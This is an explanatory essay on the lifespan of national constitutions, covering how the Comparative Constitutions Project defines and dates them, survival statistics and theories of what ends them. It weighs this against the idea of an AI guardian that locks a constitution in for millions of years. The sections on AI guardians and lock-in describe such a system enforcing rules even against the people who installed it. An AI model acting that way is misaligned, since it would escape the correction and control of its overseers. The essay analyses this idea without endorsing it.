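# How long national constitutions last, and what that implies for AI systems built to enforce one permanently

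## What counts as a constitution, its death, and an AI guardian

A national constitution is the document, or set of documents, that a state treats as its highest law. It establishes the main institutions of government, limits their powers, and in most countries lists the rights of citizens. The people who write one generally mean it to last. Zachary Elkins, a political scientist who studies how constitutions end, compares them with marriages in *Are Constitutions Like Marriage?* because the parties to both expect them to last indefinitely, but many end anyway.

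Only half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. The book opens by contrasting the United States Constitution, which took effect in 1789, with the French constitution of 1791, which lasted little more than a year and had fourteen successors. The French experience is more typical than the American one.

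Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions, arguing that an AI system whose goal is to enforce one could keep it in force indefinitely. "Constitution" and "death" have narrower meanings in the historical data than in ordinary speech, so comparing that claim with the data requires knowing how both terms are defined.

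### Which documents count

The nineteen-year figure rests on data from the Comparative Constitutions Project, which Elkins and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg founded at the University of Illinois in 2005. The project aims to cover every independent state that has existed for at least five years since 1789. It leaves out the constitutions of states and provinces inside federations. Under the rules in *The Constitutional Chronology*, a document counts as a constitution if it passes any one of three tests:

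- the country calls it a "Constitution", "Fundamental Law" or "Basic Law";
- it contains explicit provisions that make it the highest law, either because they are harder to change than other laws or because they limit future law;
- it changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an executive or a legislature.

About nine in ten texts in the data behind Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) counted as constitutions because of their titles. The rest took some judgement. Saudi Arabia treats the Quran as its highest law and has no formal constitution, so the researchers used three royal decrees of 1992 that set up the system of government, the provinces and a consultative assembly. Israel has no single founding document either, but its parliament has passed a series of Basic Laws, which qualify by title. The 2007 paper left Britain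 out, but the project now counts a group of statutes as the British constitution, following a list from the Constitution Unit at University College London. Totals from different years of the project may therefore differ a little.

A text can pass the tests and still contain very little. Bhutan's constitution of 1907 had 165 words, while India's, with its amendments up to 2002, had 115,325. Only a third of the constitutions in force when Elkins and colleagues wrote specified how the country selects its legislators, though most people would consider that a basic constitutional matter.

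Much of what governs a country lies outside its formal constitution. Political scientists often use "constitution" loosely, for the whole body of rules and habits through which a state works. Elkins and colleagues call the formal text the "big C" Constitution, and the wider structure, including electoral laws, court rulings and settled practice, the "little c" constitution. American judges have filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century text, although it doesn't explicitly give them the power to review laws. In Britain, a practice can become constitutional without anyone writing it into law.

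The project tracks the text because its adoption is a public, deliberate act with a date. Nobody has a workable way to decide where the "little c" constitution begins and ends in about two hundred countries, let alone when it dies. The choice is sensible, but it means that if a government leaves the text alone and undermines it in practice, the data will still count the constitution as surviving.

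A constitution and a regime can also end at different times. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet commissioned to give military rule a legal basis, remained in force, heavily amended, under democracy. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, had written 29 constitutions from 1844 to 2007, more than any other country, but according to Elkins and colleagues its government had remained authoritarian throughout.

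### Amendment, replacement and suspension

Most constitutions are designed to be hard to change. *What Is a Constitution?*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-making, describes the typical constitution as a higher law that a legislature cannot change unilaterally by an ordinary act. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary law is called entrenchment, and it varies in strength. Israel's parliament passes Basic Laws by ordinary majority, while an amendment to the United States Constitution needs ratification by three-quarters of the states.

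The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, were harder to change than either. Article XIII, reprinted in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII* (2024), provides that "the union shall be perpetual" and allows no alteration unless Congress agrees to it and every state legislature then confirms it. Ratification was also slow. The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 104th Congress*, dates the final signatures, by Maryland's delegates, to March 1, 1781.

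Six years later, delegates met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles but soon put them aside and drafted a new framework, as the University of North Georgia's *Articles of Confederation and the Constitution* recounts. A new government took office in 1789, after enough states had ratified but before all of them had. An amendment changes a constitution through the constitution's own procedure for change, while a replacement is a new constitution adopted without following the old one's procedure. Elkins and colleagues classify the 1789 document as a replacement because its framers ignored both their original instructions and the rules in Article XIII. In the data, a replacement counts as the death of the old constitution and an amendment does not.

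The distinction depends on the procedure used, regardless of the size of the change. South Korea has had six republics, each with a complete constitutional overhaul, but its politicians made these changes by formally amending the existing constitution, so under the project's rule it survived each time. A constitution can therefore last a long time in the data even if its founding settlement, meaning the rules and political bargains its makers fixed at the start, did not survive. Afghanistan's government, by contrast, made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Where the historical sources leave the procedure unclear, the researchers use whatever name the sources give, so some cases like Afghanistan's are counted as new constitutions.

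Elkins and colleagues checked the procedural rule against the content of the texts. They measured how closely each text matched the one before it on 92 attributes that their coders had recorded. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of answers match perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the old text doesn't help predict the new one. After a year with amendments, a constitution correlated with its earlier version at 0.98, while replacement constitutions correlated with their predecessors at 0.53.

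The gap is wide enough to justify treating amendment and replacement differently, at least on average. South Korea's overhauls are evidently exceptions, and too rare to change the average for amendments much. The lower figure also shows that countries replacing a constitution still keep a fair amount of the old one, so a death in the data seldom means that a country started from scratch.

The 0.98 may be slightly too high because of how coders produce the data. The project describes the process in *Cataloging the Contents of Constitutions*. Two people independently answer a questionnaire about each text, which now has more than 650 questions, and a senior researcher resolves their disagreements. For a small amendment, the software lets a coder import the answers for the existing text and change only those the amendment affects. This saves a lot of work, but any change the coder overlooks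 is recorded as continuity. If the coders of 2007 worked the same way, a little of the agreement comes from the method, though hardly enough to account for a difference of this size.

A constitution can also die without a successor if it is suspended, meaning formally declared no longer in force. Syria's is a recent example. On January 29, 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, leaders of 18 armed factions met at what they called the Victory Conference. The conference appointed Ahmed al-Sharaa transitional president, dissolved the parliament and annulled the 2012 constitution, according to *A Legal Political Analysis of the Constitutional Declaration* (2025) by SCM, a Syrian rights organisation. An interim constitutional declaration replaced the constitution in March.

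Even here, sources disagree on the date of death. International IDEA (2025) puts the suspension in December 2024, while the project's record puts it in 2025. The project describes each country by the constitution in force on December 31, so a difference of a few weeks over New Year changes the recorded lifespan by a year. This hardly matters for one constitution in several hundred, but it shows that lifespans in the data depend partly on coding decisions.

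Elkins and colleagues define a constitutional system as beginning when a state brings a new, interim or reinstated constitution into force, and ending when another such document replaces it or someone formally suspends it. They counted 792 of these systems between 1789 and 2006, of which 518 had ended in replacement, 82 had ended in suspension and 192 were still in force. They concede that the definition may be too formal, since it does not count a constitution as ended when a ruler ignores it without declaring anything.

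They also counted 1,677 amendments, but that number is probably too low. The project is confident that it has found nearly all new constitutions but less sure about amendments, which leave fewer records. Amendments are also much more common than new constitutions. The latest update, announced in April 2026 as *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, extends the record through 2025 and adds 74 amendments and four new constitutions, those of Tunisia, Gabon, Togo and Guinea.

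### AI guardians and lock-in

An AI guardian is an AI system that has the goal of enforcing a constitution and the power to do so. The idea comes from Forethought's essay, where MacAskill calls the system a "Constitutional-AGI" and imagines it either running a country outright or settling disputes for military and police machines built to obey the constitution. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A guardian would uphold the constitution even against the people who installed it. This distinguishes it from other uses of AI in government, such as those discussed in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), where companies and authoritarian governments might direct AI agents to enforce the law selectively or stifle dissent. No AI guardian exists. Finnveden and colleagues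 argue only that one is feasible, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal.

In AI, "constitution" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the highest law of a state. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduces a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, and the company uses this document in training.

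A guardian that worked would produce lock-in, a state in which some important feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues have millions of years in mind, far longer than any constitution has lasted, including the 237-year-old United States Constitution. They define lock-in a little differently, as the moment when real uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes.

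They prefer this to an earlier definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom a feature is locked in when it is "almost impossible to change". Ord's definition depends on what people are able to do, so it would exclude a society whose rulers could change it but are certain never to want to. MacAskill regards such cases as central to the idea.

Calling a constitution locked in is therefore a prediction about what will happen, and it can be true whether or not legal procedure entrenches the constitution. A constitution that a simple majority could amend would be locked in if no majority was ever going to want a change. Entrenchment also doesn't guarantee lock-in. The Articles of Confederation could be amended only with the consent of every state, and they lasted eight years.

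## How long constitutions last

The Articles of Confederation have a known lifespan. The United States Constitution doesn't have one yet, because it is still in force.

Almost a quarter of the constitutional systems that Elkins and colleagues counted were still in force when their data ended in 2006. Statisticians call these cases censored because observation stopped before the systems ended. Estimates of how long constitutions last depend heavily on how researchers treat censored cases.

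### Constitutions that are still in force

Suppose that a world has produced only five constitutions:

| Constitution | Age at last observation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Replaced |
| B | 9 | Replaced |
| C | 12 | Still in force |
| D | 20 | Replaced |
| E | 40 | Still in force |

One option is to leave out C and E, since their full lifespans are unknown. The other three ended at 4, 9 and 20 years, so the median is 9. This is biased towards short lives, because durable constitutions are more likely to still be in force and so be left out. Another option is to treat the present ages of C and E as their lifespans, which gives a median of 12. That may still be too low, since C and E will both last longer than their ages in the table.

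The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Elkins and colleagues used. The researcher goes through the ages at which constitutions died, works out what fraction of those under observation survived each one, and multiplies the fractions together:

- At age 4, five constitutions are under observation and one dies. Four-fifths survive, so the estimate is 0.8.
- At age 9, four are under observation and one dies. Three-quarters survive, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
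- At age 12, C leaves the sample without dying. The estimate stays at 0.6.
- At age 20, only D and E are under observation, and D dies. Half survive, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

These numbers form the survival curve, the estimated share of constitutions still in force at each age. The median lifespan is the age at which the curve first falls to one half or below, which here is 20. The three methods therefore give medians of 9, 12 and 20 for the same five constitutions. The third is the best because it counts C as having survived for twelve years and assumes only that its prospects after that are like those of other constitutions of its age.

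That assumption is questionable when the data cover two centuries. A constitution written in 1990 was sixteen years old in 2006, so the curve beyond that age comes entirely from older constitutions. If newer constitutions are more or less fragile than those, that part of the curve won't apply to them.

The data also make lifespans look slightly longer than they were. When a country had several events in one year, Elkins and colleagues kept only the last, so a handful of constitutions that began and ended within a single calendar year are missing.

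### Why the published figures differ

In an October 2006 draft, Elkins and colleagues reported that constitutions had a median lifespan of 8 years and a mean of 14.9. Nine months later, in the 2007 version, they reported a mean of 17 years and a survival curve with half of constitutions still in force at age 18. In their 2009 book, they put the median at 19.

Most of the difference between the medians of 8 and 18 years comes from the method. The 8 is evidently the midpoint of the recorded durations, like the 9 or the 12 in the example, while the 18 comes from a survival curve that allows for censoring. The dataset also grew from 736 constitutions to 792 between the two versions of the paper, but 56 more cases could hardly have more than doubled the median. The change from 18 to 19 is small enough to have come from further corrections to the data.

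The mean of 17 years is lower than the median of 18, although the few constitutions that last a very long time should pull it well above the median. The 2007 curve falls to one half at age 18 and 19% at age 50. A smooth curve through those points has a mean of about 23 years even if every remaining constitution ended at age 50. The 17 is therefore almost certainly an average of recorded durations, with censored constitutions entered at their current ages, and comes from a different calculation than the 18.

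Cambridge University Press's online description of the 2009 book by Elkins and colleagues gives a much lower figure, stating that only half of constitutions last more than nine years. The correct figure is nineteen, which appears in the University of Illinois's copy of the same description. *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (Jones, 2025) cites page 129 of the book for nineteen, and *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014), by Elkins's co-authors Ginsburg and Melton, repeats it. "Nine" is probably a typo, but it is easy to believe because it is close to the uncorrected median of eight.

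Ginsburg and Melton call nineteen years the "average predicted age at death", and Jones also writes about what the average constitution is predicted to do. They use "average" loosely to mean the median, and the mean would be several years higher.

### Short lives and long ones

About 7% of constitutions last less than two years, according to the 2007 paper by Elkins and colleagues. In Latin America and Africa, 15% end within their first year. Latin America has produced almost a third of all constitutions, so on these figures it alone would account for about five of the seven percentage points, and such early endings are rare in most of the rest of the world.

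The paper estimates that 19% of constitutions are still in force at fifty years. A later passage gives 25% without explaining the difference. The lower figure is the better one to use because it comes from the description of the survival curve.

Regional differences are large. The medians in the table below come from the 2006 draft, the only version with a full regional breakdown. They are not estimates of full lifespan.

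| Region | Median, 2006 draft | Mean, 2006 draft | Mean, 2007 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8 | 14.9 | 17 |
| Africa | 6 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Latin America | 7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Middle East | 7 | 16.0 | not reported |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 10 | 10.6 | not reported |
| Asia | 11 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Western Europe | 15 | 31.5 | 32 |
| North America | 8 | 39.4 | not reported |

The mean lifespan of constitutions in North America is almost five times the median, because the small sample includes a few very old constitutions and several that soon failed. Western Europe's lifespans are also skewed, though less so, with a median of fifteen years and a mean of thirty-two in the draft.

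Part of the gap between Africa and Europe exists because many African constitutions are recent. Half of the African constitutional events in the draft date from 1979 or later, and a constitution adopted in 1979 could have lasted at most 26 years when the data ended. But this can't explain why so many African constitutions ended in their first year.

Elkins and colleagues conclude that the average citizen outside North America and Western Europe should expect to live under six or seven constitutions. Dividing a seventy-year life by the average lifespan of a constitution in each region gives about that number for Africa and Latin America, but closer to four for Asia.

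Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of the more than 900 constitutions written since 1789, or about 1.5%, had lasted a hundred years by 2014. They note that two of the fourteen, Canada's and New Zealand's, may be a different kind of constitution, since each consists of several documents. Argentina's has a gap of seventeen years. Only the American and Norwegian constitutions had lasted two hundred years.

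The 1.5% understates a constitution's chance of lasting a hundred years, because most of the 900 were written after 1914 and could not have reached that age by 2014. In the 2006 draft, only a quarter of constitutional events had taken place by 1923. If that proportion holds for the larger count, roughly two hundred constitutions were written early enough to last a hundred years by 2014, and the fourteen that did so are about 7% of them.

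The period that produced the oldest surviving constitutions also wasn't unusually stable. Ginsburg and Melton counted 37 constitutions from 1789 to 1814, of which two are still in force. By the end of 1814, France was on its seventh constitution, and Haiti and the Netherlands had each written five.

### How the risk of death changes with age

The hazard rate is the chance that a constitution ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. In the invented example, four constitutions reached age nine and one of them ended at that age, so the hazard rate at age nine was one in four.

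Elkins and colleagues had no firm expectation about whether the hazard would rise or fall with age. A constitution might become more vulnerable as its provisions no longer suit the society it governs. For instance, 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution covered railways and telegraphs. But people may also grow attached to an old constitution and organise their politics around it, making it harder to remove. The first effect could be stronger at some ages and the second at others.

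Elkins and colleagues changed their estimate of how a constitution's risk of ending varies with its age in each version of their work. In the 2006 draft, the risk peaked in the early forties and again at around 140, an age with hardly any cases. In 2007 the two peaks were near ages ten and thirty-five, with no sign of the risk settling down until almost fifty. The book has a single peak at age fifteen. In the passage that Elkins quotes in *Are Constitutions Like Marriage?*, the risk at that peak is roughly 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions, and it falls to 20 per 1,000 by age fifty.

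A peak that moves this much between versions is weak evidence that any particular age is dangerous. The yearly death rates jump around and had to be smoothed, and the position of a peak can depend on the amount of smoothing and on a few reclassified cases. The 2007 version mentions generational turnover as a possible reason for dangerous ages, but the data don't establish that such ages exist. The evidence for a gradual fall in risk at later ages is stronger. The statistical model uses a formula in which the hazard changes steadily with age, a choice based on the conclusion that decline was the main pattern.

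The book's hazard curve also conflicts with the book's median lifespan of nineteen years. The curve peaks at 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year. Even if the risk stayed at that peak, 59% of constitutions would survive nineteen years (0.973^19), and it would take until the twenty-sixth year for half to die. Because the risk is lower at every other age, the curve's true median must be later still. For half of all constitutions to die within nineteen years, the hazard would have to average about 36 per 1,000.

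Other evidence supports the higher rate. If 7% of constitutions end within their first two years, the hazard is already about 36 per 1,000 a year in that period. The main statistical model in the 2007 paper by Elkins and colleagues covers 571 replacements in 12,454 country-years, a crude rate of 46 per 1,000.

Smoothing could explain some of the discrepancy, since averaging across neighbouring ages flattens a peak. But smoothing mostly moves deaths from one age to another, and to explain the whole discrepancy it would have to remove a quarter of them. A curve based only on replacements would also be too low, but suspensions made up only 82 of the 600 deaths in the 2007 data.

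A more likely explanation is that the hazard curve comes from a regression model, with conditions such as war and wealth set at typical values. *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), the chapter that contains the curve, aims to separate the effects of a constitution's design from those of its environment, which requires a model of this kind. A constitution in typical conditions would face a lower risk than the average across all conditions, because a minority in very dangerous conditions raises the average. This explanation is a guess. Until someone confirms it, the nineteen-year median deserves more trust than the 27 per 1,000, which is best used only to describe the curve's shape.

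### A constant-hazard approximation

For rough calculations it helps to pretend that the hazard is the same at every age. If a fraction *h* of surviving constitutions dies each year, the share still in force after *t* years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The median is the age at which S(t) equals one half, so *h* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the median. With a median of 19 years, *h* = 0.693 / 19 = 0.0365, which means about 36 of every 1,000 constitutions end each year. The mean lifespan under this formula is 1/*h*, or 27 years.

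| Age | Share in force, by the formula | Share in force, from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | about 93% |
| 18 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 16% | 19% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3 of the 37 constitutions from 1789–1814 (8%) |
| 200 | 0.07% | 2 of the same 37 (5%) |

The fit is good for the first fifty years, for a formula with only one number in it. The first three rows compare the formula with the 2007 survival curve, and the last two compare it with Ginsburg and Melton's counts. Only the earliest group in those counts is old enough to provide a figure for two hundred years.

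The formula fails after a hundred years. Starting from 37 constitutions, it predicts one survivor at a hundred years, and the actual number, three, is not shockingly higher. But at two hundred years it predicts only 0.025 survivors, and there are two. The risk of a constitution ending must therefore fall a lot as it gets old.

By 2014, the fourteen constitutions on Ginsburg and Melton's list had been in force for a combined total of about 790 years after reaching age 100. Four ended during those years: Sweden's in 1974 after 165 years, Liberia's in 1980, Colombia's in 1991 and Switzerland's in 2000. That is about five per 1,000 years in force, a seventh of the rate in the formula. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even ten would have put the rate at only 13 per 1,000.

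The hazard rate for a population of constitutions can fall with age even if no individual constitution becomes safer. Suppose that half of all new constitutions belong to fragile countries, where they last twelve years on average, and half to stable ones, where they last thirty-two, and that age makes no difference to the risk within either group. Constitutions in fragile countries tend to end sooner, so by age fifty about 93% of the survivors are in stable countries, and the overall hazard has fallen. Elkins and colleagues suggest that constitutions "crystallize" with age, and some may, but the hazard curve alone can't distinguish crystallizing from this kind of sorting.

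If age itself protects a constitution, anyone who wants a new one to last only has to get it through its first few decades. If the sorting explanation is right, a constitution in a fragile country will face the same risk after fifty years as after five.

By the same formula, to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, a constitution would need a hazard of about 0.7 deaths per 1,000 a year, roughly a fiftieth of the historical average. For a million years, it would need 0.7 per million. The first rate is well below even the rough estimate for constitutions more than a hundred years old. No constitution has been observed at anything like either age, so the case Finnveden and colleagues make for AI-enforced institutions lasting millions of years has to rest on an argument that AI would remove the causes of death, rather than on extrapolation from past constitutions.

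### Whether lifespans have shortened

The average lifespan of a constitution was 21 years through the First World War and has been 12 years since, according to the 2007 paper by Elkins and colleagues. This difference is poor evidence that constitutions have become more fragile.

Elkins and colleagues had already given the two figures, 21 and 12 years, in their 2006 draft, where they called them medians. They can't be medians, because the draft's median for all constitutions is 8, and the median of two groups combined can't be lower than the medians of both. They make sense as means, since with a quarter of constitutions in the earlier group, they average a little over 14, close to the draft's overall mean of 14.9. They fit the 2007 paper less well, because its overall mean had risen to 17 while the two period figures stayed the same. Elkins and colleagues may have carried them over without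 recalculating.

According to a footnote in the 2007 paper, the figures allow for censoring. If they are instead averages of recorded durations, as the match with the draft suggests, then recent constitutions could only have short durations, since one adopted in 1990 could contribute at most sixteen years.

Better evidence comes from the 2007 paper's statistical model, which accounts for censoring. It estimates hazard ratios, the factors by which different conditions multiply the hazard rate. Constitutions adopted since 1945 have a hazard ratio of 1.72 relative to those adopted before 1919. At that ratio, if the hazard rate is constant over time, a constitution that would otherwise have had even odds of lasting 25 years has even odds of lasting only about 15. The ratio for constitutions adopted from 1919 to 1944 is 1.25, which is too close to 1 to rule out chance.

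The model controls for wealth, ethnic division, democracy and the age of the state, among other factors, but not for region. A fall in the average lifespan of constitutions could therefore reflect a change in where they were written. Most African and many Asian states became independent after 1945, and their constitutions could lower the world average even if constitutions in every older state lasted longer than before.

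Jones has evidence that constitutions in some regions have come to last longer. France's thirteen constitutions adopted before the end of the Second World War lasted 12 years on average, and its two since then have averaged almost 40. The average rose from 12 years to 29 in Spain and from 21 to 49 in Portugal. None of the 25 countries in his group of western Europe, the United States and Canada has adopted a new constitution this century. The mean for all 95 constitutions in the group is 43 years, although it is about three years higher because he dates the British constitution from 1689.

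For Latin America and the Caribbean, he reports mean lifespans of about 18 years before 1945 and 31 years since then. These figures exaggerate the improvement. His mean for all the region's constitutions is 15 years, and an overall mean can't be lower than the means of both its parts. He must have averaged each country's average, which gives a Caribbean island with one constitution since independence the same weight as the Dominican Republic, which has had ten since 1945.

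Jones lists separate figures for nineteen Latin American and Caribbean countries that had constitutions both before 1945 and since. Weighting each country by its number of constitutions gives a mean lifespan of about 12 years for the earlier period and between 16 and 17 for the later one. The improvement is smaller but still there, and it will grow as the current constitutions age. However, Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay and Uruguay have all replaced their constitutions more often since 1945.

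Jones and the 2007 model could both be right. Constitutions in Europe and much of Latin America have become more durable, while many new states have replaced theirs quickly. The post-war decline would then reflect which countries joined the sample more than a general change in modern constitutions. Neither source has a model that compares each country with its own past, which would settle the question.

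### The record through 2026

Version 6 of the Comparative Constitutions Project's chronology adds 81 observations from 45 countries and covers more than 20,600 country-years. The announcement did not include a new median lifespan for constitutions. Scholars still cite nineteen years, a figure from data that are now two decades old.

The additions suggest that constitutions have recently been ending less often. At a rate of 36 per 1,000 a year, about seven of the world's roughly 190 constitutions should end annually, or fourteen over 2024 and 2025. The update lists new constitutions for Gabon, Togo and Guinea in those years, and an interim one for Syria. If that list is complete, the rate was less than a third of what the formula predicts. Two years is a short period, but a slowdown would fit Jones's findings and the increasing age of the world's constitutions. His list of constitutions in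 force in 2025 includes two that have passed 100 years since Ginsburg and Melton made their count, Mexico's of 1917 and Liechtenstein's of 1921.

At least one country has adopted a new constitution since the chronology's data end. About 87% of voters in Kazakhstan approved a draft in a referendum on March 15, 2026, according to HeinOnline's *Tracking Constitutional Change Around the World* (2026). It was due to take full effect on July 1. If the project's researchers classify it as a replacement rather than an amendment, Kazakhstan's 1995 constitution will enter the data with a lifespan of 31 years, well above the median.

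The other changes that HeinOnline highlights from early 2026 are amendments. Nicaragua lengthened the presidential term to six years and abolished dual citizenship, Barbados added rules against legislators changing party, and Mexico reduced the working day. The project's data treats all three constitutions as continuing, so the recorded age of each increases by a year.

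## What ends a constitution

Nicaragua's government wanted a longer presidential term and got it by amendment, so the constitution survived. Hugo Chávez also wanted a longer term, but opponents in Venezuela's legislature kept him from getting it by amendment, and in 1999 he oversaw the replacement of the constitution. Elkins and colleagues built the theory in their 2007 paper around choices like these, arguing that most decisions to replace a constitution go back to an earlier decision by the executive (the president, monarch or prime minister who runs the government) about whether to obey the constitution's limits.

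### The executive's decision

The theory takes the form of a decision tree:

1. A shock, such as a war or an economic crisis, either happens or doesn't.
2. The executive obeys the constitution or transgresses its limits.
3. An executive who transgresses can stay inside the constitution, by amending it or obtaining a favourable reinterpretation, or go outside it, by replacing or suspending it.
4. People with some power to resist, such as politicians, officials and citizens, either punish the executive or acquiesce.

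Only replacement and formal suspension end the constitution.

A shock matters because it changes what the executive stands to gain. During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. Indira Gandhi suspended elections in India during the emergency of 1975–77. Both constitutions survived. A shock can also bring in a new executive who feels less bound by the old rules. But the theory doesn't require a shock, since a president nearing the end of a final term has a motive to break the rules even in calm times.

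An executive who expects strong resistance at step 4 will probably obey, or at least stay within the constitution. Easy amendment makes replacement less necessary, and easily amended constitutions do last much longer in the 2007 data. But it may also tempt an executive who would otherwise have obeyed to amend the constitution instead. The theory therefore predicts that easy amendment will help constitutions last without necessarily protecting the limits they contain.

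Term limits are useful for studying how leaders try to escape constitutional constraints, because everyone knows when a term is due to end. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley et al., 2020) traces the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in power. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried.

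| Strategy | How often it failed |
|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40% of attempts |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | Never |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | Once |
| Install an obedient successor | Two-thirds of attempts |
| Delay elections | About a third of attempts |

Amendment was by far the most common way presidents tried to escape a term limit, appearing in 66% of attempts. The other four methods together appeared in 44%, so some presidents must have tried more than one. Amendment leaves the constitution in force, so a count of constitutions that ended misses most of these episodes. Every attempt that used a new constitution succeeded, probably because a president who can get one adopted is already strong.

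When attempts failed, it was usually because of popular resistance and seldom because of courts. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay burned their national legislatures. In a milder case, a constitutional amendment proposed in Brazil in 2025 would have widened legislators' immunity from prosecution. *A Year in Constitution-Building* (Oancea, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of people protested and the Senate rejected the amendment unanimously.

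### Why nobody outside enforces a constitution

If a company breaks a contract, the other party can go to court, and the state will enforce the ruling. A constitution has no such outside enforcer, because the state is the party it is meant to restrain and judges have no army of their own. For this reason the political theorist Russell Hardin argued that constitutions aren't contracts. An AI guardian would in effect be an attempt to supply the missing enforcer.

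People inside the country have to enforce the constitution, and they face a coordination problem. Suppose an executive violates the rights of two groups, A and B, and both groups are needed to stop him. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

| | B resists | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A acquiesces** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both groups resist, they keep their rights. If neither resists, they lose some rights but avoid punishment. If only one resists, it loses its rights and is punished.

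Two of the four outcomes, both groups resisting and both acquiescing, are stable, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each group expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will resist with probability *p*, resisting is worth 3*p* to A and acquiescing is worth 1, so A resists when *p* is above one-third. Repression works partly by raising this threshold. If lone resistance led to prison or death and was worth −3 instead of 0, A would resist only if *p* were above two-thirds.

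A written constitution can raise *p*. It defines in advance what counts as a violation, so when the executive commits one, each group knows that the other recognizes it too. A rule against a third term does this better than a rule against abuse of power. If the executive expects both groups to resist, he won't transgress, which makes the constitution self-enforcing. Elkins and colleagues give the example of Mexico, where no president has successfully breached the one-term limit since the constitution of 1917.

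This also suggests why none of the presidents whom Versteeg and colleagues studied simply ignored the constitution, as rulers had done in nine earlier cases between 1870 and 1993. An amendment or a court ruling gives some citizens a reason to think the president has not violated it. But passing an amendment is a public event, which gives opponents an occasion to organise.

Elkins and colleagues call the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which acquiescing is the best choice whatever others do, but the payoffs they describe don't fit that label. They rank joint resistance above joint acquiescence and lone resistance last, as in the table, where A does better by resisting if B resists. The difference matters for their argument because a written text couldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where A would acquiesce even if A was certain that B would resist.

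A prisoner's dilemma may still describe a large crowd better. One person among a million can stay at home, avoid the risk and enjoy the same rights if the others win. Parties, unions and churches can overcome this incentive by rewarding or pressuring their members, so they matter more to enforcement than the two-group table suggests. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018) similarly argue in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* that, without leaders and organisations, ordinary citizens rarely mobilise beyond occasional outbursts.

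The political scientist Barry Weingast pointed out that an executive can violate only some citizens' rights, taking from B and giving some of the proceeds to A. If A then gains more by acquiescing than by resisting, A will acquiesce whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will probably give up too. Weingast considered this the natural state of a society divided by ethnicity, religion, ideology or wealth. On his account, a constitution enforces itself only once its citizens agree on limits and will defend them even when the rights being violated are someone else's.

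Adam Przeworski, another political scientist, argued that if election winners can use office to make their advantage permanent, the losers have to fight the first time they lose, because waiting only weakens them. Constitutions last when they lower the stakes of losing. Weingast and Sonia Mittal include this among their three conditions for a stable constitution. As Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains it, citizens who fear for their property and safety will often support action outside the constitution to remove the government that threatens them. The citizens who are supposed to enforce a constitution can therefore also end it.

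Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer have some evidence that much of a constitution's enforcement comes from the balance of power between political groups. They compared constitutions whose adoption needed the cooperation of at least two independent groups with constitutions that one group could adopt alone. On an index of liberal democracy that runs from 0 to 1, countries where adoption needed cooperation rose by 0.27 between the decade before the process began and the decade after adoption, and the others rose by 0.11. In the more detailed models, the extra gain was no longer distinguishable from zero after five to seven years. Their explanation is that the agreement holds while its parties are still strong enough to defend it. The index measures how a country is governed rather than how long its constitution lasts, so this supports the mechanism but doesn't show that constitutions adopted through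 cooperation last longer.

### Which shocks are dangerous

The main statistical model in the 2007 paper by Elkins and colleagues, with its 571 replacements across 185 countries, uses the Weibull formula, in which the hazard rate for a constitution of age *t* is

h(t) = λp·t^(p−1) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The part before the multiplication sign is the baseline risk, which falls steadily with age if *p* is below 1. Each *x* is a condition, such as a recent coup, and exp(*b*) is its hazard ratio. The ratios multiply, so a constitution facing conditions with ratios of 2 and 1.5 has three times the baseline risk.

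The last column of the table gives rough 95% ranges, worked out from the paper's standard errors.

| Condition | What the ratio compares | Hazard ratio | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | A coup this year or in the last two, against none | 2.21 | 1.7–2.8 |
| Defeat in war | Defeat or an imposed settlement, against neither | 1.52 | 1.1–2.1 |
| New constitutions next door | Each one in the last five years | 1.12 | 1.06–1.18 |
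| Shift towards autocracy | Each point on a democracy scale | 1.09 | 1.05–1.13 |
| Shift towards democracy | Each point on the same scale | 1.02 | 0.98–1.06 |
| Ordinary change of leader | A change this year or in the last two, against none | 0.83 | 0.67–1.03 |
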